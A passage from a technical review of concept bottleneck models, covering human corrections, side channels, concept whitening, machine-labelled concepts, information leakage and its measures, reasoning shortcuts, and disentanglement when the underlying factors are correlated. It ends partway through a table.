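In both tasks, people did better with concepts than with no support, but the improvement over seeing only the model's answer was not statistically significant. People mostly used the corrections as intended. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. With emails, where concepts such as "operational tone" are more subjective, they changed 22% of the wrong values and 9% of the right ones.

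About a third of the people who could adjust concepts never did so. When they were excluded, that group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer, a difference that was just statistically significant. Excluding them means the comparison is no longer fully randomised, since people who adjust concepts may also be more careful. Bogani and colleagues argue that greater care can't fully explain the difference, because excluding people who never adjusted concepts had no comparable effect for emails.

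### Letting more information through

A strict bottleneck discards whatever its concepts don't cover. If two species differ only in leg colour and no concept mentions legs, the model can't tell them apart. One remedy is a side channel, a set of unlabelled values $z$ that also feeds the answer, so that $y=f(c,z)$. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys several designs of this kind. But the side channel can also carry information about the named concepts. If it encodes bone spurs, setting the bone spur unit to "absent" removes only part of their effect on the answer.

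Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, instead replace each concept's single number with a vector. For every concept, the model computes one vector $v^+$ for "present", another $v^-$ for "absent", and a probability $p$ that the concept is present. It passes on the mixture

$$p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

A person corrects the concept by setting $p$ to 0 or 1. Because $v^+$ depends on the picture, it can encode what a bird's stripes look like as well as the fact that it has them. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero reported that these networks were at least as accurate as networks without concepts, and gained more from corrections than standard bottlenecks did.

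But the concept's name describes only $p$, and the vectors could also encode leg colour. Such extra information in a concept unit is called leakage. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage can occur even when each unit is a single number, if the model passes on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values.

Concept whitening keeps the whole layer and changes its axes. In the version from *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), the first step subtracts the mean $\mu$ from the layer's values $z$ and multiplies the result by a matrix $W$:

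$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the values. Every coordinate then has variance 1 and no correlation with the others. Rotating the result by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves these properties, since $(QW)^\top(QW)=W^\top W$. Unlabelled data left the same freedom in the case of size and brightness. Concept whitening uses example pictures to choose the rotation, so that pictures of concept $j$ have high values on axis $j$.

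If pictures of stripes average (0.6, 0.8) after whitening, for instance, a rotation of 53 degrees moves that average to (1, 0), on the first axis. A second concept has to use an axis at right angles to the first, which will fit badly if its pictures average (0.8, 0.6), only 16 degrees from the stripes average.

Whitening needs example pictures for each concept rather than labels on every training picture. It loses no information as long as $W$ is invertible. However, later layers also receive the unnamed axes, and the network's prediction may depend mainly on those. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies whitening to a family of crystals, using an approximate $W$ because the exact calculation is slow and unstable.

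Models that generate data have a greater need for unnamed information, because no list of concepts describes everything in a picture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the solution of Ismail and colleagues, who placed an unknown channel beside the named concepts. The generator receives both. Training combines the usual generative loss with a concept loss and an orthogonality loss:

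$$L=L_{\text{gen}}+\alpha L_{\text{concept}}+\beta L_{\text{orth}},\qquad L_{\text{orth}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big|\cos(w_i,u)\big|.$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for concept $i$, $u$ is the vector for the unknown channel, and training averages the loss over a batch. The cosine between the two vectors is 0 when they are at right angles, and 0.6 when $w_i$ is (1, 0) and $u$ is (0.6, 0.8).

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses an orthogonality loss to stop the unknown channel from merely transforming the named concepts, which would weaken people's control over the output. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) adds similar concept and orthogonality losses to an agent's world model.

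Vectors at right angles can still contain the same information. Suppose the vector for size is (size, 0) and the unknown channel is (0, size). The cosine between them is zero for every picture, yet the unknown channel contains an exact copy of the size. A generator could use only this copy, and changing the named concept would then have no effect on the output.

### Aligning a finished network

People can also look for concepts in a network that they don't want to retrain. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, do this with orthogonal Procrustes alignment. They collect a frozen model's internal values for $N$ pictures in a matrix $Z$, after subtracting the mean, and the annotations for $p$ concepts in a matrix $S$. They then look for $p$ directions, all at right angles, along which the internal values match the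 annotations:

$$\min_{\Omega}\|Z\Omega-S\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Omega^\top\Omega=I.$$

A standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition $Z^\top S=U\Lambda V^\top$, gives the solution $\Omega=UV^\top$ directly, without gradual training. Further directions at right angles to those in $\Omega$ hold everything that the annotations don't cover.

Take the earlier example in which a model's two coordinates are the difference and the sum of size and brightness, each divided by $\sqrt2$. With annotations for size and brightness, the formula gives

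$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}0.71&-0.71\\0.71&0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first and second coordinates by 0.71 and adding the results recovers the size exactly. The annotations made it possible to undo the rotation, which could not be detected from unlabelled pictures.

The formula gives the exact minimum of the squared error if there are as many concepts as coordinates, as here, or if the internal values are whitened. Otherwise, it maximises the overall agreement between the directions and the annotations, $\mathrm{tr}(\Omega^\top Z^\top S)$, but other directions may have a smaller squared error.

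An alternative is to fit a direction for each concept separately, which allows the directions for related concepts to overlap. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) adds an adjustable penalty when these directions are not at right angles to each other. Without the penalty, directions for correlated concepts can stay entangled. If the penalty is too strong, the directions will be at right angles but no longer match their concepts.

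Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the network uses a direction. For example, Bender and colleagues used a public dictionary of 6,144 sparse autoencoder features to examine a classifier that separates railway freight cars from passenger cars. The feature that dominated these pictures responded to trains in general, which doesn't help tell the two kinds apart.

Researchers looked for the features that mattered to a classifier by changing one feature at a time, turning the result back into a picture, and checking whether the classifier's answer changed. They found that it relied partly on a view down the railway tracks. Retraining it to ignore the tracks raised its average accuracy across combinations of car type and tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%. A bottleneck makes such checks easier because the network has to compute its answer from the named units, but any one of those units may still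 have a weight of zero and so no effect on the answer.

### Letting machines propose the concepts

The cost of concept labels limits how widely people can use bottlenecks (Sinha and Zhang, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*). Many recent methods therefore get both the concepts and the labels from other models. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A language model is prompted for short descriptions that would help to distinguish the classes, such as "the object is round". A vision-language model then scores how well each description fits each picture.

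Three methods do the second step differently. LaBo and LF-CBM use CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, to measure how close each picture is to each description. LaBo predicts the answer directly from these similarities, while LF-CBM trains a separate network to reproduce them. VLG-CBM uses an object detector that accepts text descriptions and marks where each concept appears in the picture.

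Debole and colleagues combined a pretrained vision model with a small number of human labels. For each concept, their method fits a Gaussian process, which estimates that concept's value for a new picture from labelled pictures that the vision model represents similarly. The Gaussian process also estimates its uncertainty, and they used this to choose which concepts to ask about next. They began with 40 labelled pictures and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340.

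They tested this on 3D Shapes, CelebA (celebrity photos), Derma (skin lesions) and CUB. The table gives the average F1 score for the concepts, where 1 is perfect. The hybrid columns show results with two vision models, CLIP and DINO.

| Data set | Share labelled in hybrid | All human labels | Best without human labels | Hybrid, CLIP | Hybrid, DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | 0.71% | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
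| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Machine labels alone worked fairly well for birds and poorly elsewhere. On 3D Shapes, a model that predicted that every concept was absent would score roughly 0.46, so 0.57 is weak for such simple pictures. On skin lesions, the three methods did little or no better than guessing at ranking pictures with a concept above pictures without it.

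These failures can be hard to notice from the final answers. On CelebA, where the task was to predict gender, the three methods scored 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.96 for the bottleneck with all human labels. But the three methods' concept scores were only 0.54 to 0.58.

A few hundred labelled pictures closed much of the gap, though how much varied by dataset. The hybrid did worse than the fully labelled bottleneck on 3D Shapes and CelebA, about as well on skin lesions, and, with DINO, better on birds. On birds, the hybrid started with a strong pretrained vision model while the fully labelled bottleneck learned from scratch, so the result doesn't show that 340 labelled birds are more informative than all 4,800. In a fairer comparison on birds, the hybrid with CLIP came within about three points of a linear predictor that used CLIP's representation and all the labels.

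The number of pictures also understates the labelling work. Labelling all 112 attributes of 340 birds would take 38,080 judgements, though labelling only the most uncertain concepts can reduce this. For their sparrow model, Bogani and colleagues used 28,470 labels for just six concepts, all on photographs of other species. They then needed only 51 photographs of the two sparrows to train the part of the model that tells them apart.

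## Does a unit named after a concept carry only that concept?

A concept unit usually outputs a score, such as 0.7 for "striped chest", and people judge the unit by whether its scores fall on the right side of a threshold. Birds with scores of 0.7 and 0.9 both count as striped. But the next layer receives the exact numbers, so it can treat the two birds differently. If the difference between 0.7 and 0.9 reflects something other than stripes, the unit has leakage, even if its scores always fall on the right side of the threshold.

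### Odd and even digits

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and then trained a second network to tell from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The training and test pictures contained no 4s or 5s, and half showed odd digits. The true answer for both concepts was therefore always "no", for odd and even digits alike, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

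Training did not reward the first network for encoding parity, because it finished before the parity task began. The network's scores still carried information about parity because a score depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". In an invented example, a 9 that looks slightly like a 4 might score 0.03 and a round 0 might score 0.0001. Both scores round to "no", but a second network can tell them apart. In the experiment, the "is a 4" scores correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the pictures vary most, and that position predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random boundaries also captured much of the information in the data, and more leaked as the number of these concepts grew.

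Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with a simpler second stage, which copies the majority answer of the three most similar training examples. It was right 67.3% of the time with scores and 50.5% with rounded values.

Leakage can mislead someone who reads the second network's weights. The "is a 4" score helps to predict parity even in data without any 4s. So if a score for "increased tremors" helps to predict Parkinson's disease, one can't safely conclude, as one normally would, that tremors and the disease go together in the data.

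### Measuring leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information about the answer $y$ that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ still provide once the true concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c\,|\,c)=H(y|c)-H(y|\hat c,c).$$

In the digit example, the true concepts leave parity completely uncertain, so $H(y|c)$ is 0.69 nats. Predicting parity with 69% accuracy requires reducing that uncertainty to 0.62 nats or less, so at least 0.07 nats leaked.

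*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition of leakage and estimates it with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the true concepts, and the other also receives the predicted ones. If their average losses are 0.50 and 0.35 nats, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.15 nats. On simulated data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimates generally rose and fell with the leakage, most reliably when the classifiers were boosted trees. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values need caution.

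Ragkousis and Parbhoo fit a decision tree to true yes-or-no concepts to find where leakage occurs. For each group of examples at the end of a branch, they then check whether splitting the group by a concept's score improves the prediction. Any improvement measures the leakage in that group.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage about the task separately from leakage about other concepts. For concept $i$, their concepts-task leakage is

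$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

If the true label for bone spurs removes 20% of the uncertainty about an arthritis grade and the bone spur unit removes 35%, the score is 0.15. Interconcept leakage compares two units in the same way. It uses the information they share, scaled by their entropies, which can be written $r(a,b)=I(a,b)/\sqrt{H(a)H(b)}$:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\ r(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-r(c_i,c_j)\big).$$

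The measure is positive when the units for bone spurs and swelling carry more information about each other than the true labels for those concepts carry about each other. Averaging it over concepts or pairs of concepts gives a score for the whole model.

The task score can differ from the conditional definition. If the bone spur unit also encodes swelling, and swelling helps predict the grade, the task score rises. The conditional definition doesn't count this, because it treats the true value of swelling as already known. The task score can also miss leakage. Before scaling, the subtraction equals $I(\hat c_i;y|c_i)-I(c_i;y|\hat c_i)$, where the second term is what the unit has lost about its own concept. The score is therefore zero if the unit loses as much as it leaks.

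Leakage may not show up in ordinary accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on 3D Shapes that got essentially every concept and every answer right. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values. One model did as well as a final layer trained on true values, while the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower because its final layer had relied on details of the predicted concept scores that the true values lack. The new leakage scores ranked these two models correctly. Across eight data sets, the correlation between the task score and the accuracy lost in this way ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

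A low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average task leakage of 0.05 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which gives each concept a vector. A third model scored 0.002 because it bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the picture. These figures come from one training run per model.

### Concepts labelled by foundation models

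Leakage matters even more when other models supply the concept labels, because there may be no human labels to compare the units with. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, tested such systems on data sets that do have human labels. To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the answer. Starting with the weakest, they added one concept at a time and trained two classifiers to predict the answer, one from the true labels and one from the corresponding units. Their leakage score is how much better the classifier using the units did on average, scaled so that 1 is the maximum.

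The table compares a bottleneck trained on human labels with LF-CBM, which learns from CLIP's similarity scores, and VLG-CBM, which learns from an object detector's labels. A perfect score is 1 for both answers and concepts.

| Data set | Model | Answers | Concepts | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | Human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 3D Shapes | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 3D Shapes | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
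| CelebA | Human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| CelebA | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | Human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| CUB | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On 3D Shapes, where the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object, LF-CBM performed almost perfectly even though its units matched their names poorly. The human-labelled bottleneck predicted the concepts almost perfectly on the same images, but its units still leaked information beyond those concepts. High accuracy on a concept therefore doesn't ensure that its unit carries only that concept.

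The low leakage on birds may not mean that the units encode only their named concepts. If the true bird attributes almost identify the species, as they do when every bird of a species gets the same labels, the units can add little information about the species, and the score stays near zero whatever they encode. VLG-CBM's leakage on 3D Shapes was low simply because its units carried little information about the answer.

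The detector's machine-generated labels had an average precision of 97% on birds but 18% on 3D Shapes, perhaps because it had rarely seen such artificial pictures. Earlier studies of these systems had reported higher accuracy on birds with up to ten thousand machine-written concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary lets more information through even when the concepts are meaningless, which fits what Mahinpei and colleagues found with random boundaries.

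### Why concept labels leave room for leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires a unit to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the unit from encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input image.

Suppose a unit outputs a number $z$, and the model gives the concept a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. For a striped bird, the concept loss is 0.018 nats if $z$ is 4 and 0.002 if $z$ is 6. The unit could therefore use 4 for one striped species and 6 for another with a difference in loss of only 0.016 nats. Weighting the concept loss ten times as heavily raises that difference to 0.16 nats, but identifying the species may reduce the species-classification loss by more than that.

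Parisini and colleagues found that a stronger concept loss reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. When the weight on that loss rose above about 10, models learned the task badly or leaked more. Leakage also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the final layer was too simple to capture the relation between the concepts and the answer. In concept embedding models, though, stronger concept training increased the information that each vector carried about other concepts.

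Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise a unit for departing from a fixed value, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. With a penalty of $\tfrac12(z-3)^2$, where $z$ is the unit's value, the striped bird's loss is 0.5 at 4 and 4.5 at 6, so the unit can no longer distinguish the two species without increasing the loss. If the penalty fully succeeds, the unit carries only its concept, and the model cannot use anything that the list of concepts omits.

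Rounding every score to 0 or 1 is a blunter way to remove the extra detail. It solved the digit problem but also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which the concept was impossible to determine for one class, so uncertainty about the concept was a useful clue to the class. Rounded scores gave 52% accuracy. When they instead ran the concept network many times with random units switched off, rounded each result and averaged them, accuracy rose to 95%, while accuracy on the digit test stayed at 50%. The average is still a graded score, though, so it could leak extra detail on other tasks.

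Rounded values can also leak when there are many of them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million pictures, whatever the questions are. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) warns of leakage through irrelevant yes-or-no concepts. Parisini and colleagues, by contrast, treat rounded models whose final layer learned from the true labels as free of leakage by construction. That layer could not learn from the concept network's mistakes, although the mistakes may still contain information.

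Named units can still leak when a side channel is available to carry the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent numbers. The concepts were whether each number was positive, and the answer was whether at least two were. They measured predictions by the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC of 0.875, but a bottleneck with units for only those two reached 0.999, so the units must have encoded the third. When an unlabelled unit was added, the named units still carried information beyond their own concepts. The new unit didn't represent the missing concept consistently and sometimes carried information about the named ones.

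Concept whitening didn't prevent leakage, since uncorrelated units can still depend on each other. In a digit task, Mahinpei and colleagues could predict any of three concepts from any of the layer's concept dimensions.

### GlanceNets

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) designed a model for alignment, which means that each named unit follows a single factor and moves in one direction as that factor increases. A GlanceNet is a variational autoencoder with both labelled and unlabelled latent variables. It uses both kinds to reconstruct the image but only the labelled ones to predict the answer, so the unlabelled ones can't pass extra information to the prediction.

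GlanceNets matched the true factors better than ordinary bottlenecks in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered three data sets and five amounts of labelling, and had similar accuracy in 14. But good matching didn't stop leakage. In their version of the parity test, Marconato and colleagues trained the models on only 4s and 5s and tested them on the other eight digits. They measured leakage as accuracy rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. Leakage was about 28% for an ordinary bottleneck, equivalent to 64% accuracy, and about 2% for a GlanceNet.

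The improvement came from a separate step that rejects unfamiliar pictures. It rejects a picture if its code is too far from the typical codes for the training classes, or if the model redraws it badly. About 85% of the test digits failed this check, and the researchers gave those a random answer. Without the check, leakage went back up to about 30%. Rejecting unfamiliar pictures is sensible, but it doesn't reduce leakage on familiar ones.

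Marconato and colleagues later pointed out two further weaknesses. GlanceNets match the factors that generate the data, which may differ from a person's vocabulary, and they need a moderate number of labels.

### Reasoning shortcuts

A unit can also fail by carrying something simpler than its name implies. This is a known problem in neurosymbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. The rule for adding the digits is fixed, but the digits aren't labeled. The model could classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. It would then classify a 3 and an 8 as 1 and 0, and still correctly predict that their sum is odd.

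This is a reasoning shortcut, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines as a solution that fits the training answers as well as possible with concepts that don't match the true ones. A task can have many shortcuts. If the model reads both digits in the same way, any reading that preserves the parity of all ten digits, or reverses it for all ten, fits the training answers. That gives $2\times5^{10}$, or about 19.5 million readings, only one of which is correct. Labelling the 3s would still leave about 2 million.

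A leakage test wouldn't detect that the model reads digits as 0 or 1, because this misreading adds nothing to what the true digits already reveal. The model's good performance wouldn't expose it either, until the model was given a new task. Bortolotti and colleagues describe a driving model that confuses pedestrians with red lights, because the car must stop for both. If someone later added a rule that ambulances may pass red lights, this confusion could be deadly. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that people are likely to assume a concept means what its name suggests, so they may not anticipate the danger.

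The problem gets worse when the model also learns the rule. Suppose the training pairs are two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A model can then reduce each digit to 0 or 1 and subtract the second from the first. That gives the right answer for every training pair, but a 2 followed by a 3 gives −1. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that the intended concepts and rule can be recovered under certain conditions, but in their experiments common remedies often failed to recover them.

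*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method can quickly check every rule set in advance. Labels for every value of every concept remove the ambiguity directly, which is one reason bottlenecks with full human labels are less prone to shortcuts than models that learn concepts only from answers.

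### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that researchers should stop trying to eliminate leakage. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a task will need. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles, for instance, if its list omits "scales". If users insist on accuracy, the missing information has to reach the answer somehow. The sensible goal is then to control leakage, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls benign if it meets two conditions. For a model with named concepts $\hat c$ and unlabelled values $z$, they are

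$$I(y;z|c)\approx I(y;x|c),\qquad I(y;\hat c_i\,|\,z,\hat c_{-i})\approx I(y;c_i\,|\,c_{-i}),$$

where $c_{-i}$ means all the concepts except $i$. Under the first condition, called sufficiency, the unlabelled values hold everything relevant in the picture $x$ that the concepts omit. Under the second, localisation, what each concept contributes to the answer stays in its own unit.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training, which is the error in the answer after every named concept has been set to its true value. In the main test, on birds, the model had only 22 named concepts and 500 unlabelled values. It identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for a bottleneck restricted to the same 22 concepts. It predicted the concepts about as well as the restricted bottleneck and benefited more from corrections. The two models also relied on similar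 concepts. For each species, they shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, close to the 4.5 shared by two restricted bottlenecks trained from different random seeds. Without the intervention loss, the model with unlabelled values shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. But people usually correct only a few concepts, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, found in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that these partial corrections often make predictions worse. They also proved that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. A correction changes the named concept but leaves the unlabelled values as they were, which can create a combination that the final layer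 was not trained on. The original defence had described benign leakage as necessary for accurate and correctable models, but had not claimed that it was enough.

On birds, the intervention loss made full correction slightly beneficial on average. But 91.2% of random sequences of corrections at some point raised the average error above its level with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error reduced this share to 51.4%, with almost no change in accuracy. The harm was usually small, but a person correcting a few concepts still can't assume that each correction helps.

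The defence is less convincing if the aim is to understand how the model reaches its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. An incomplete list doesn't determine the bird's species, but a strict bottleneck's answer still follows entirely from the listed concepts, so a person can see exactly why it made a mistake. The more accurate model gets its extra 26 percentage points of accuracy from values that nobody has named.

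The five largest weights alone don't show how much of the variation in the total comes from their inputs. Suppose five named concepts have weights of 1, 500 other inputs have weights of 0.1, and all the inputs vary independently and by the same amount. Together, the 500 other inputs move the total as much as the five concepts do, since $0.1\sqrt{500}=\sqrt5$, so the five concepts account for only half of the variance.

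Parisini and colleagues instead advise against using a concept-based model for a task if the concepts can't predict the answer well and no more labels are available. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so the model may encode signs of spread in the tumour grade unit. A doctor who corrected the grade would then also change what the model had encoded about the spread. A separate channel would be safer if it kept that information out of the grade unit, but the doctor still couldn't tell from the named concepts why the model recommended the treatment.

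## What happens when human concepts are correlated?

A unit for body height can help predict foot length without any leakage, because tall people tend to have long feet. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair as its main example. People treat the two as separate concepts because anyone can imagine a tall person with small feet. A model that learns only from photographs of real people may combine them into one "size" variable. Methods that search for independent variables are especially prone to this, since foot length and height aren't independent.

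### A perfect fit requires entanglement

The 2019 impossibility theorem implies that when the factors are independent, disentangled and entangled codes can both fit unlabelled data perfectly. Träuble and colleagues showed that correlation favours the entangled codes. Their Proposition 1 concerns a model with a factorised prior over its latent variables, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$, and data whose true factors have a distribution $p^*(c)$ that doesn't factorise. It assumes that some smooth function with a smooth inverse turns one distribution into the other. The model can then match the true distribution of the data if and only if its latent variables are entangled.

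The proof compares the factors that the model would generate with the real ones. If the model draws each combination of factors correctly, its average log-likelihood falls short of the best possible value by

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(c)\,\|\,p_\theta(c)\big),$$

where $p_\theta(c)$ is the distribution of factors in the pictures it generates. In a disentangled model, each factor depends on its own latent variable, so independent latent variables produce independent factors. The real factors are dependent, so the two distributions differ and the divergence is above zero.

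For a worked example, let $F$ be foot length and $H$ height, each measured in standard deviations from the average. Both follow a standard bell curve, and their correlation is 0.8. Height then splits into a part that foot length predicts and a part that it doesn't:

$$H = 0.8F + 0.6E,\qquad E=\frac{H-0.8F}{0.6}.$$

$E$ also follows a standard bell curve and is independent of $F$, so a model with the latent variables $F$ and $E$ can fit the data perfectly. But $E$ measures height beyond what foot length predicts, rather than height itself. Someone one standard deviation taller than average has an $E$ of 0.33 if their feet are also one standard deviation longer than average, and 1.67 if their feet are of average length. A person can safely read foot length from $F$, but raising $F$ by 1 while $E$ stays fixed also makes the generated person 0.8 standard deviations taller.

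A model that keeps $F$ and $H$ as its independent latent variables loses at least

$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-0.8^2)=0.51\text{ nats}$$

per example. It loses them by generating people who hardly exist. For instance, it makes someone with feet two standard deviations above average and height two below about five million times too likely.

The penalty shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens, to 0.09 nats at a correlation of 0.4 and 0.02 nats at 0.2. Other biases, such as a VAE's tendency toward variables with uncorrelated errors, could easily outweigh a penalty that small, so the proposition isn't enough to predict what trained models will do.

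### The study of 4,260 models

Träuble and colleagues tested this by adding correlations to 3D Shapes, dSprites and the robot arm images of MPI3D. They chose two factors, rescaled each to run from 0 to 1, and drew their values with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(c_1-c_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

All other factors varied independently. They set $\sigma$ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7, which gives correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 when the values are evenly spread. They trained 2,880 models with the six unsupervised methods from the earlier study of 12,600 models, and another 1,380 models on pairs of pictures.

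The entanglement score is based on how heavily boosted trees, trained to predict each factor, rely on each latent variable. For two factors, the score is the highest level of reliance at which shared latent variables still connect them, so a higher score means the two are harder to separate. The table compares the correlated pair's score with the median score of the other pairs.

| Correlated factors | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs |
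|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and viewing angle (3D Shapes) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Rotation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of the arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two datasets, perhaps because models separate the factors poorly there even without a correlation. Weak correlations did little harm on any of the three, as expected from the small penalty in nats.

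When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated in the 3D Shapes dataset, two latent variables typically each encoded both factors. One followed the main trend, in which both rise together, and the other followed departures from it. The equivalent variables for people would be $F+H$ (overall size) and $H-F$ (height relative to the feet). After rescaling, these are independent and fit the data as well as $F$ and $E$ do.

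Most standard disentanglement scores did not reveal the mixing of the correlated pair, because they average over all the factors and one badly mixed pair barely changed the average. When Träuble and colleagues computed the scores on that pair alone, only DCI disentanglement clearly showed the mixing.

However, the models could still represent unusual combinations. The most disentangled model trained on strongly correlated 3D Shapes data could redraw large objects at small viewing angles, which its training data almost never contained. Its codes for these pictures extended the pattern of the familiar ones, so size and angle could both still be recovered, although no single latent variable stood for either.

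This explains why a few labels can help afterwards. Träuble and colleagues used labels for the two correlated factors to find the two latent variables that mixed them, fitted a linear regression from those variables to the factors, and replaced the variables with the regression's predictions. With 100 labels, the score for size and viewing angle fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the next strongest. Under the strongest correlation, 10,000 labels lowered the score only to 0.15, about twice the score of the other pairs.

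The regression fails when more than two latent variables share the mixture, or when a factor has no natural order. For object colour, Träuble and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network trained on 1,000 labels. The score fell from 0.30 to 0.16 when colour was correlated with size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 when it was correlated with viewing angle. They drew the 1,000 examples evenly from all combinations of factor values. Doing the same for foot length and height would require finding and labelling many short people with very long feet.

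Träuble and colleagues got better results by training on pairs of pictures that differed in exactly one factor. They used the Ada-GVAE, which treats the latent variables that change least between two pictures as shared. Many of the models achieved a perfect DCI disentanglement score, whatever the strength of the correlation, even though both pictures in a pair always followed the correlated distribution. Two people who differ only in foot length differ in both $F$ and $E$ but have the same $H$, so confining each change to as few variables as possible favours the human concepts. Such pairs are plausible for a robot arm that moves one joint at a time, but they hardly exist for people, because nobody can photograph a person before and after a change in foot length alone.

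### Full labels don't settle it

*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) showed that labelling every example for both concepts doesn't solve the problem. In its simplest case, a linear model learns to predict the true values of two factors, which have a correlation of 0.8, from a noisy measurement of each. The table gives the variance explained and the formula for predicted foot length, taking foot length and height as the two factors.

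| Training objective | Correlated data | Uncorrelated data | Predicted foot length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81 × foot + 0.14 × height |
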